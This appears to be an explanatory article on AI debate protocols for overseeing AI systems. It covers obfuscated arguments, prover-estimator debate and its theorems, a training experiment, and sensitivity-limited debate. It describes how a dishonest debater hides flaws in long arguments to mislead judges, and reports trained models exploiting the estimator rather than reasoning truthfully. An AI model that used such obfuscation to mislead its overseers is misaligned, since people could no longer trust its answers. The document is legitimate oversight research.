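The problem came up in debates between people. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues were using questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

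Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the pressure must differ between the pipes, so one must squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't point to the mistake.

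Barnes and Christiano continued the experiments in 2020. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates, along with contractors. The team recruited judges through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, but many paid little attention or reasoned poorly. The team then required judges to get all five questions on a reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

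By then the rules included cross-examination and a way to focus each round on one disputed claim. These dealt with earlier problems such as ambiguity and evasion, but not with obfuscation. The researchers wrote dishonest arguments for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaws without checking every claim. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

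The honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two of them had about 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The debaters barely disagreed about the lowest-level claims. In the largest disagreement, one debater gave a claim a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

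Dishonest debaters also used the tactic in free-form debates, though it was less clear how much the tactic helped there, because they could also change the subject or deliberately misinterpret their opponents.

These debates showed that the problem can occur, but not how often. The researchers reported no win rates and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In April 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that the team had not firmly established by experiment that debaters can construct such arguments. The team had written and reviewed a number of them and judged that a person could get good at it with practice. She said some of the mechanics arguments might look suspicious to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what to expect.

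### Writing the whole argument out

Another reader asked why the debaters couldn't write out their full arguments at the start and quote from each other's, so that Bob could point to any unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works, and that a practical debate would probably look much like it, but only when the argument is short enough to write down, which is the same limit as in the single-step check. Barnes and Christiano add that if there is enough computation to write out and check every step, an elaborate debate is unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate human judges could read the whole proof.

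Obfuscated arguments greatly reduce the theoretical power of debate. Debaters with unlimited computation can settle every problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is like NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking the witness and has a small chance of error.

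In practice, this excludes much of what experts know. An expert can reasonably be 90% confident about many more questions than they can settle with a written argument that a layperson can check line by line. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, Alice could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite Bob to challenge either figure. Neither model will remember the results in enough detail to know which figure is wrong.

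Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust an argument that nobody had checked in full if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Later protocols developed the idea of robustness, either by having Bob assign probabilities to subclaims or by rejecting arguments that depend on a single subclaim.

### Planting a question Bob can answer

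Before those protocols appeared, Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way to expose Alice without finding the flaw in her argument. She claims to know that none of the intervals contains a factor, so Bob can test whether she can answer such questions. He picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the intervals for the new number. If the copy says that no interval contains a factor, Bob can choose to continue the debate on this planted question, and he wins by revealing a factor. If the copy answers correctly, he has to attack a step in Alice's original argument.

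The test works only if Bob can create a question together with its hidden answer, and Alice can't tell that question apart from the ones that come up in real debates. If Bob picks his primes in a slightly unusual way, Alice might recognise the test and truthfully say that she doesn't know, while still bluffing about the original number.

Bob can create questions like this for several other hard problems. To make a long logical formula with a known solution, he chooses the values of the variables first, then writes clauses that those values satisfy. To hide a large group of mutually connected points in a network, he picks the points and adds the missing links between them.

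A reader asked why the copy of Alice couldn't always answer "I don't know". Irving replied that one would need an argument that the planted and original questions are similarly hard. Her ignorance about the planted questions would then be evidence that she was bluffing about the original one. He and Brown-Cohen did not know how to define that similarity usefully.

Irving also thought that weaker forms of obfuscation were common but easier to handle. If the task is to find the best design, Alice may offer the best one she has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. One can give Bob more computation and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't help with factoring, where Bob can do a great deal of extra work without getting a better answer until he finds a factor.

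### A puzzle Bob can't plant

Brown-Cohen and Irving found a problem that defeats the test. The problem uses a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random. Given a text x, the task is to find a string w that makes the hash of x and w together all zeros.

Suppose the hash has 256 bits and w has 300. Each of the 2^300 possible strings has a 1 in 2^256 chance of working, so almost any x should have about 2^44 (18 trillion) solutions. Finding one would still take around 2^256 attempts. Alice can divide the possible strings into intervals and claim that none contains a solution. Bob can be almost certain that she is wrong, but he can't find a solution for her x or for any x of his own, so he has nothing to plant.

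Planting becomes easy if the task changes slightly, to finding a string whose hash equals a given target. Bob can pick the string first, compute its hash, and use the result as the target. The target looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the string. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that this works because Bob can choose the output, whereas in the original puzzle the output has to be all zeros.

They also considered restricting debates to problems where every checking rule is as likely to come up as its opposite. Bob could then pick any proposed solution and reverse the rule if the solution failed. But that restriction would still allow problems that no limited debater can be expected to solve. For example, it is easy to tell whether a network has a route shorter than a given length between two points, but telling whether it has one longer than a given length that visits no point twice is NP-hard,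 meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### Whether factoring is still hard

The factoring example works only as long as Bob can't factor the number. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, RSA-2048 was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, but AI had helped people factor smaller challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave both factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

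These records came from better engineering of a known method. Based on how that method scales, *Is RSA broken?* roughly estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take a trillion GPU-years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure.

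On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common bases for encryption (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Filippo Valsorda thinks the US government's advice points to small elliptic curves, partly because it still allows some uses of RSA (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). Hurst doesn't think the public wording settles the matter.

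A much faster way to factor may therefore exist in private, but nobody has published one, so the example still holds for debaters limited to public methods. If Bob learned to factor RSA-2048, he could name the false interval and win. Alice would then need a different problem where it is easy to show that a solution exists but hard to find one, such as the hash puzzle.

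## Prover-estimator debate: assigning probabilities to subclaims

When Alice claims that none of 100 intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048, Bob can estimate how likely each interval is to contain one, even if he can't tell which interval does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built their 2025 protocol on this difference. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the answers. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, so Bob never has to pick one to attack. She gains only if she can tell that Bob's probability is wrong and in which direction.

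Brown-Cohen and colleagues later revised the paper. They kept the structure of the debate but changed the rewards and the condition that arguments must meet.

### The rules

The levels of the debate are numbered from d at the top to 0 at a leaf. The stake at level k is r^k, where r is a fixed number below 1. Each round therefore multiplies the stake by 1/r, until it reaches 1 at the leaf. In the revised version, a debate goes as follows:

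1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns r^(d+1) if the result matches her answer.
3. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution for the subclaims, which means a probability for every possible combination of answers.
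5. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination, and the agreed rule computes what that combination implies for the current claim.
6. Alice is paid according to how far the implied answer differs from Bob's earlier probability.
7. Alice picks one subclaim, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

At a leaf, a person's answer takes the place of the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

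Suppose Bob gave a claim a 20% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She earns 0.8 times the stake if the drawn answers imply that the claim is true, and loses 0.2 times the stake if they imply that it is false. She breaks even on average if a fifth of the draws imply that the claim is true, so she gains only if Bob's new estimates don't fit his old one. If she says "too high" instead, her gains and losses swap. If she says "about right", she earns nothing.

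### Fresh copies at the leaf

The last question, called the leaf question, is about the bits at a few positions in the implicit proof. A fresh copy of Alice supplies the bit at each position, given only the original question and the position number. The judge then uses those bits to answer the leaf question.

For example, the leaf might ask whether a study's record, at positions 40,001 to 40,400, justifies excluding the study from the caffeine review. The protocol then runs 400 copies. As in cross-examination, the separate copies commit Alice to one description of the study, so she can't change it between a debate where she wants the study excluded and one where she wants it included.

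### Why a hidden flaw earns almost nothing

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument that requires 100 subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to pick one to attack, he would miss the flaw 99 times in 100.

In the new protocol, Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. Every combination of truth values drawn from his distribution contains one false subclaim and so implies that the main claim is false. This agrees with what he said about the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two. Bob needs a joint distribution for this because if he gave each subclaim an independent 99% chance of being true, all 100 would be true in about 37% of draws, and Alice could gain from the mismatch.

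Alice then picks a subclaim, which Bob has given a 99% chance of being true. If it is true, his error is 1/q, or one percentage point. But Alice doesn't know whether it is true. If she says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 times the stake 99% of the time and loses 0.99 times the stake 1% of the time, so on average she gains nothing. If she splits the subclaim into 100 further subclaims and again hides any flaw, Bob's error on each falls to about 1/q², or a hundredth of a percentage point.

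If Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, she could pick the false subclaim, say that 99% was too high and collect nearly the whole stake. The protocol therefore still works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If a true claim depends on all 100 subclaims, he can call it false and say that one of them is false, without knowing which. His estimates are consistent, and Alice can show only that he is off by one percentage point on a single subclaim. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable.

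In the first version of the paper, a decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if errors of less than ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the probability of the main claim by less than ρ × ε. Each subclaim's probability may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post about the paper, give an example where believing each subclaim with 90% probability should mean believing the main claim with 95%. An error of 10 percentage points in the subclaims becomes an error of 5 in the main claim, so ε is 0.1 and ρ is 1/2.

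The revised version drops the fixed ε. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, any joint distribution that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε gets the main claim wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Under this definition ρ is normally at least 1, and a smaller ρ means that errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim less.

Suppose two thirds of the studies in a large literature support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. Bob can make that happen in every draw only by giving the supporting studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. An average error of 25% in the subclaims then becomes an error of 100% in the claim, so ρ = 4. For a claim that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, an average error of 1% is enough, so ρ = 100.

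Splitting a transcript into halves is as unstable as a decomposition can be. Both halves have to be correct, so ρ = q = 2, and the protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q. The number ρ is the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use in their later protocol, where Bob can reject an argument for being too sensitive.

### What Theorem 6.1 guarantees

The revised protocol sets r = 1/ρ. Its main theorem has two parts, which both concern average earnings.

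The completeness result assumes that on at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and that her decomposition is ρ-stable on at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions. She then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on average over the random draws, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. This holds against any Bob, however much computation he uses.

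Soundness covers every strategy Alice might use, including unstable arguments made of subclaims that nobody can answer. For any margin η above zero, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where the average is taken over questions as well as random draws. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²), where n is the length of the question in bits, and any of its gates can call Alice's strategy.

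If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob limits her to about 80% of what she could earn by always being right. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that amount for always being right is 1/256.

### Why a lying Bob loses

A small example shows how the growing stakes protect Alice. Suppose six of nine trials support caffeine, and Alice correctly claims that most do. Overturning the majority takes two errors among those six, so ρ = 3 and r = 1/3. The debate has one round of decomposition, and people can judge each trial directly. The table shows Alice's average earnings.

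| What Bob does | Initial reward | Consistency check | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the main claim 100% and is honest about the trials | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Gives the main claim 10%, then is honest about the trials | 0.011 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Gives the main claim 10% and gives the six supporting trials 70% each | 0.011 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.311 |

In the second row, Bob's honest estimates imply that the main claim is true, which contradicts his 10%. In the third row, he avoids the contradiction by saying that two of the six trials are wrong 90% of the time. His estimate for each of the six is then off by 30 percentage points, which Alice exposes at the leaf.

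The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose Bob's probability for the current claim is off by a, and his probabilities for the subclaims are off by at most b. By stability, the drawn answers imply the wrong result with probability at most ρ × b, so Alice earns at least r^k × (a − ρb). This bound can be negative if b is large, but Alice then picks the subclaim where Bob's error is b and can win back r^(k−1) × b in later rounds. This equals the r^k × ρb she gave up, because r = 1/ρ.

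When we add the rounds together, everything cancels except the effect of Bob's first error. If that error is e, Alice loses r^(d+1) × e at the start and gains at least r^d × e later, which is more. Bob's best strategy against an honest Alice is therefore to be honest too.

### Why a lying Alice gains nothing

The soundness proof has to produce good probabilities for Bob without assuming that he can work out the answers. It uses a weaker aim called indistinguishability, which requires only that Alice can't tell, on average over the questions, whether a set of answers came from Bob's distribution or from the truth.

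The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob's probabilities by online gradient descent, a method that makes repeated small corrections:

1. Bob starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. The construction looks for a simple test, built from calls to Alice, that tells Bob's answers from the true ones by at least a margin δ.
3. If such a test exists, the construction shifts Bob's probabilities in the direction that weakens it, then adjusts them so that they still add up to 1.
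4. The process repeats until no test succeeds.

A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to a constant multiple of 2^q/δ², however hard the subclaims are. The circuit expresses uncertainty about hard questions, and Bob needs a correction only where Alice could exploit an error.

Alice's earnings are one of these tests. If she could reliably spot Bob's mistakes, her earnings would distinguish his probabilities from the truth, and the construction would already have corrected those probabilities. So she earns less than 2δ on average in each later round. The initial reward exceeds what her accuracy justifies by at most δ. Setting δ to η/(2d + 1) gives the limit in the theorem.

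Nobody can run this construction in practice, because each correction compares Bob's probabilities with the right answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him some other way. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a proof that the exponential-time step is necessary, or for natural assumptions that would make it unnecessary.

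### Alice commits first

The second theorem concerns the equilibrium that training should aim for. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that does best when the follower gives the best reply to it. This differs from a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does. Here Alice leads and Bob follows.

Let τ be a small error rate. Theorem 6.2 assumes that Alice can answer the subclaims on all but a fraction τ/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that her arguments are stable on all but the same fraction. It also allows each player's expected earnings to fall short of the best strategy's by less than τ/ρ^(d+1). Under these conditions, Alice correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5τ of the questions.

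The 5 comes from adding up the allowances. An honest Alice could earn at least (1 − 2τ)/ρ^(d+1). If she is wrong on a fraction w of questions, Bob can limit her to (1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) plus the margin η, which the theorem sets to τ/ρ^(d+1). Imperfect play by the two sides adds less than 2τ/ρ^(d+1). So she would switch to honesty unless w were below 5τ.

These allowances are strict. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and τ = 1%, the theorem guarantees better than 95% accuracy only if Alice's arguments are unstable on at most one in 25,600 questions.

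For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They suggest getting Bob's probabilities from repeated samples or from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next words. They also point out that a designer can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked, because it falls below the expected level if no stable arguments are available. This test is reliable only if Bob plays close to his best reply, since a poorly trained Bob would let a lying Alice get just as much reward.

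The verdict in a single debate is weak evidence, because Bob only has to be right on average over many questions. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness. Another weakness they identify is that Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. They expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides.

### How much computation Bob needs

In the first version of the protocol, suppose ε = 1/8, ρ = 1/2 and the question has length n = 64^4, about 17 million. The debate has depth 3, and r = 1/64. The initial reward is (1/64)^4 = 1/n, while the stake at the leaf is 1. Bob has to keep Alice's other earnings well below one 17-millionth of the stake at the leaf. Because the size of Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², this requirement alone multiplies the circuit's size by more than n², or about 3 × 10^14.

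The revised rewards are less extreme. With ρ = 4 and the same depth, the initial reward is 1/256, and the corresponding multiplier is about 65,000. For an error rate τ of 1%, the multiplier is about 655 million.

The number of subclaims, q, matters even more. Bob's circuit keeps a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers, and it may need a number of corrections proportional to 2^q. Together these contribute a factor of 2^(2q) to the first version of the bound. The revised bound has 2^(3q) because Bob also has to write out the whole distribution.

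| Subclaims per claim (q) | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 20 | 1 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^18 |
| 64 | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^57 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, so this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question. The bound applies to one way of building Bob, and a trained model might need far less. But the proof gives no practical assurance for a claim with dozens of subclaims, such as a review of 99 papers.

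Savings also depend on how ρ compares with q. The margin η must shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), so Bob's circuit grows with depth roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full tree has q^d leaves. His work grows more slowly than the tree only if q is greater than ρ². For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims, which makes 2^(3q) at least 2 × 10^15.

Prover-estimator debate may need fewer training debates than ordinary recursive debate. In recursive debate, if Bob attacks subclaims at random, he finds a single hidden flaw about once in q^d tries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, q^d is about 970,000 and ρ^d is 64.

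### Independent supporting evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe one way to make an argument stable, which is to support each claim at the bottom of the argument with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. John von Neumann used the same idea to make reliable computers from unreliable parts. If nine independent studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, a majority will be misleading only about 0.09% of the time.

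The first version of the paper proved that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but the amount needed is large. For ε = 1/8, ignoring unspecified constant factors, the construction takes a vote over about 42 items for each of 64 inputs, which makes q about 2,700. The factor 2^(2q) then has more than 1,600 digits. The votes also repeat at every level, so a debate of depth 3 needs 42³, or about 74,000, independent pieces of evidence for each claim at the bottom.

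The judge can't confirm inside the debate that the evidence is independent. Suppose the nine studies all used the same questionnaire, which has a 10% chance of being misleading. Each study alone looks as reliable as before, but now they all fail together. The majority is therefore wrong 10% of the time, and still would be if a thousand more studies used the same questionnaire.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, analyses this kind of shared blind spot. It shows that if the errors of any two items of evidence have a correlation of 1%, no number of items is worth more than 100 independent ones. A judge would be unlikely to notice such a small correlation by inspecting items one at a time. The post suggests estimating it from past debates, although Alice could behave well until she had built up a good record.

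Safety depends on independence if the oracle's answers represent fallible evidence rather than the truth. The soundness theorem doesn't require stability, so if people judge each leaf correctly, a lack of independent evidence means only that an honest Alice may be unable to earn her reward, and the protocol fails to answer the question. But if each piece of evidence is fallible, a shared flaw can mislead the judge about all of them. Bob gains nothing by predicting the truth if the judge will rule the other way, so the debate can end with high confidence in a false answer.

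### Barnes's criticism

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and understood that it would change in the second version. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still cited the paper under its original title.

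Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, asked her to explain it. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from a protocol where such arguments threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. The 2020 problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given.

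The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward only if her argument is stable. Barnes noted that this excludes any argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The protocol does fix a problem with earlier recursive debates, where a liar could win just by making the flaw hard to find, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile.

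Barnes saw two ways forward. One is that obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she expected exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translated text.

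The other is a protocol that recognises when debaters would know where a flaw was. When debaters discuss a proof that a primality test works, they can use mathematical concepts to tell quickly whether a proposed step is right, but they have no similar shortcut for the 100 intervals. A judge who could detect this difference could trust some long, fragile arguments.

Pfau proposed a test to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another particular theorem. The judge wouldn't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

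Another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or her internal reasoning. The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full training experiment with the protocol. Alice and Bob were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They debated multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages that are often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

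Training ran for up to 100 rounds. It updated Bob every round to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and updated Alice every fifth round by reinforcement learning. The debates did not produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

Guan and Hou conclude that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, and that gradient-based training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. Their concern is reasonable, since the soundness proof doesn't show how to find Bob. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. Even before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability. He also learned from the judge's labels on subclaims instead of playing the zero-sum game in the theorem. To represent stability, Guan and Hou took a majority vote over repeated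 checks at the leaves, which makes the judge more consistent but doesn't make an argument higher up the tree less fragile.

### Open problems

One problem AISI lists is whether any of the factors in the size of Bob's circuit can be removed, or whether the bound is tight. AISI traced the factor that is exponential in q to the first definition of stability, in which each estimate depends on earlier answers. The revised definition no longer has that form, but the factor remains because Bob must still represent every combination. AISI also asks for protocols that work when Bob has less computation, and for a completeness proof that doesn't require Alice to estimate probabilities so accurately.

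Most real arguments have at least one fragile point. For example, Alice might have to restate a vague question more precisely before presenting any evidence, and a bad restatement could undermine the rest of the argument. The first version's theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows where these points are. AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at these points do less damage than deliberate ones, and asks for a weaker form of stability that only has to rule out deliberate mistakes. For some fragile arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use probabilities only for the other subclaims.

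The protocol also drops the 2018 game's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. Bob can doubt a subclaim but can't explain why or offer evidence against it. AISI asks whether a new protocol could restore counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without bringing back obfuscation.

Finally, the theorems concern correct answers, but some questions have no answer that Alice can defend correctly. The equilibrium theorem doesn't restrict what she says on those questions. AISI would like a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least return the model's best guess. Its first suggestion is to call an answer honest if no small circuit with access to the model's abilities could do much better than chance at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

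## Sensitivity-limited debate: rejecting arguments that hang on one subclaim

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs probabilities good enough that Alice can't exploit their errors, and nobody has a practical way to find them. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives him a much easier task. He works out how easily a few wrong subclaims could overturn Alice's conclusion, without estimating whether any claim is true. If they could do so too easily, he wins immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

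### The rules

Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims, a number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one yes or no. She loses if these answers don't imply the answer she has already given to the current claim.
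2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that subclaim.

After d rounds, the judge answers the one question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

### A vote among 99 papers

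Suppose an AI agent has finished a social science study whose statistical model rests on an assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Alice says that 66 papers do. A majority is 50, so if her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, and she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of getting one she is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity of her argument is the inverse of that chance, 66/17, or about 3.9.

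If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a false claim about just one of them overturns her conclusion. Bob's chance of finding that claim could be as low as 1 in 50, so the sensitivity is 50. With ρ = 4, she loses as soon as she makes this argument, even if all of it is true.

| Papers Alice counts as supporting | Errors needed to overturn her conclusion | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to the fifth power |
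|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 4,800 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | about 110 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 30 |

If the argument has five levels like this one, the last column gives roughly the average number of debates needed to expose a lie. The full tree has 99^5 leaves, about 9.5 billion.

The limit also makes lying harder. Without it, if only 49 papers support the assumption, Alice could reach a majority by lying about one. With ρ = 4 she has to claim at least 66, and so lie about 17, because claiming 65 would give a sensitivity of 65/16, just over the limit.

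### Fractional block sensitivity

The general definition works for any combining rule. Call a set of Alice's answers sensitive if reversing all of them, and no others, changes the conclusion. Now give every sensitive set B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each answer i, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, or fbs, is the largest total weight that this allows:

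fbs = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the sets containing i is at most 1, for every i

In the example with 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive set. We can spread weight evenly over all these sets until every paper reaches its limit of 1. The papers then carry 66 units in total. Each unit of weight on a set adds one unit to each of its 17 papers, so the total weight on the sets is 66/17.

If the weights had to be whole numbers, the chosen sets could not overlap. The answer would then be 3, because 66 papers contain at most three separate groups of 17. This whole-number version is the older measure called block sensitivity. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces the fractional version to a 2013 paper by Avishay Tal.

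### Where Bob's probabilities come from

The definition is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner called its dual. Here the dual puts weights t_i on single answers. Every sensitive set must contain answers with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to use as little weight as possible:

fbs = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the answers in B is at least 1, for every sensitive set B

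A standard theorem guarantees that both programs have the same optimum. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing sets together and the second as hitting every set. Bob solves the second program and divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, so he picks among the 66 with equal probability.

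The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the original question was vague, and Alice's conclusion holds only if she has restated it fairly and most of the 99 papers support her. An unfair restatement would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the restatement gets a weight of 1. The total is now 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob picks the restatement about 20% of the time, while an even choice among all 100 subclaims would pick it only 1% of the time. The restatement adds 1 to the sensitivity, which keeps Alice's argument within a limit of 5.

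Bob's calculation can be hard when the rule is complicated. With 99 subclaims there are up to 2^99 sensitive sets, so he needs a shortcut such as the symmetry of a majority vote.

The two programs also describe a game. One player secretly reverses a sensitive set of answers, and the other picks one answer, hoping it was reversed. If both play optimally, the second player succeeds with probability 1/fbs, where fbs is the fractional block sensitivity. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* uses a similar game to study a verifier who has a claimed copy of some data and compares it with the original in a few random places. The expected number of comparisons the verifier needs is within a constant factor of fbs.

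### Why Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her argument has passed both checks. At least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have implied the correct conclusion. Let B be the set of all her wrong subclaim answers. Reversing only these gives the true answers, which imply the opposite of her conclusion, so B is a sensitive set.

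The weights on B therefore sum to at least 1, while all the weights sum to at most ρ. So Bob picks an answer in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another wrong answer. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, so Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), either by failing a check along the way or by reaching the judge with a wrong answer.

With five levels of the 66-paper kind, this probability is about 1 in 880, which we can also see by counting leaves. The top claim is false only if at least 17 of its 66 supporting subclaims are false, each of those is false only if at least 17 of its own subclaims are, and so on. Alice's argument has 66^5 leaves, about 1.25 billion, and at least 17^5 of them, about 1.4 million, must be false for the top claim to be false, so a single false leaf isn't enough.

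One debate is weak evidence, so the judge should hold many and reject Alice's claim if she loses any of them. About 4,100 debates, each needing at most one human answer, would catch a false claim with 99% probability. In general, Li and colleagues' method needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question. With a single-step check on the whole tree, the judge would answer only one question, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves.

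### Bob doesn't need to find the flaw

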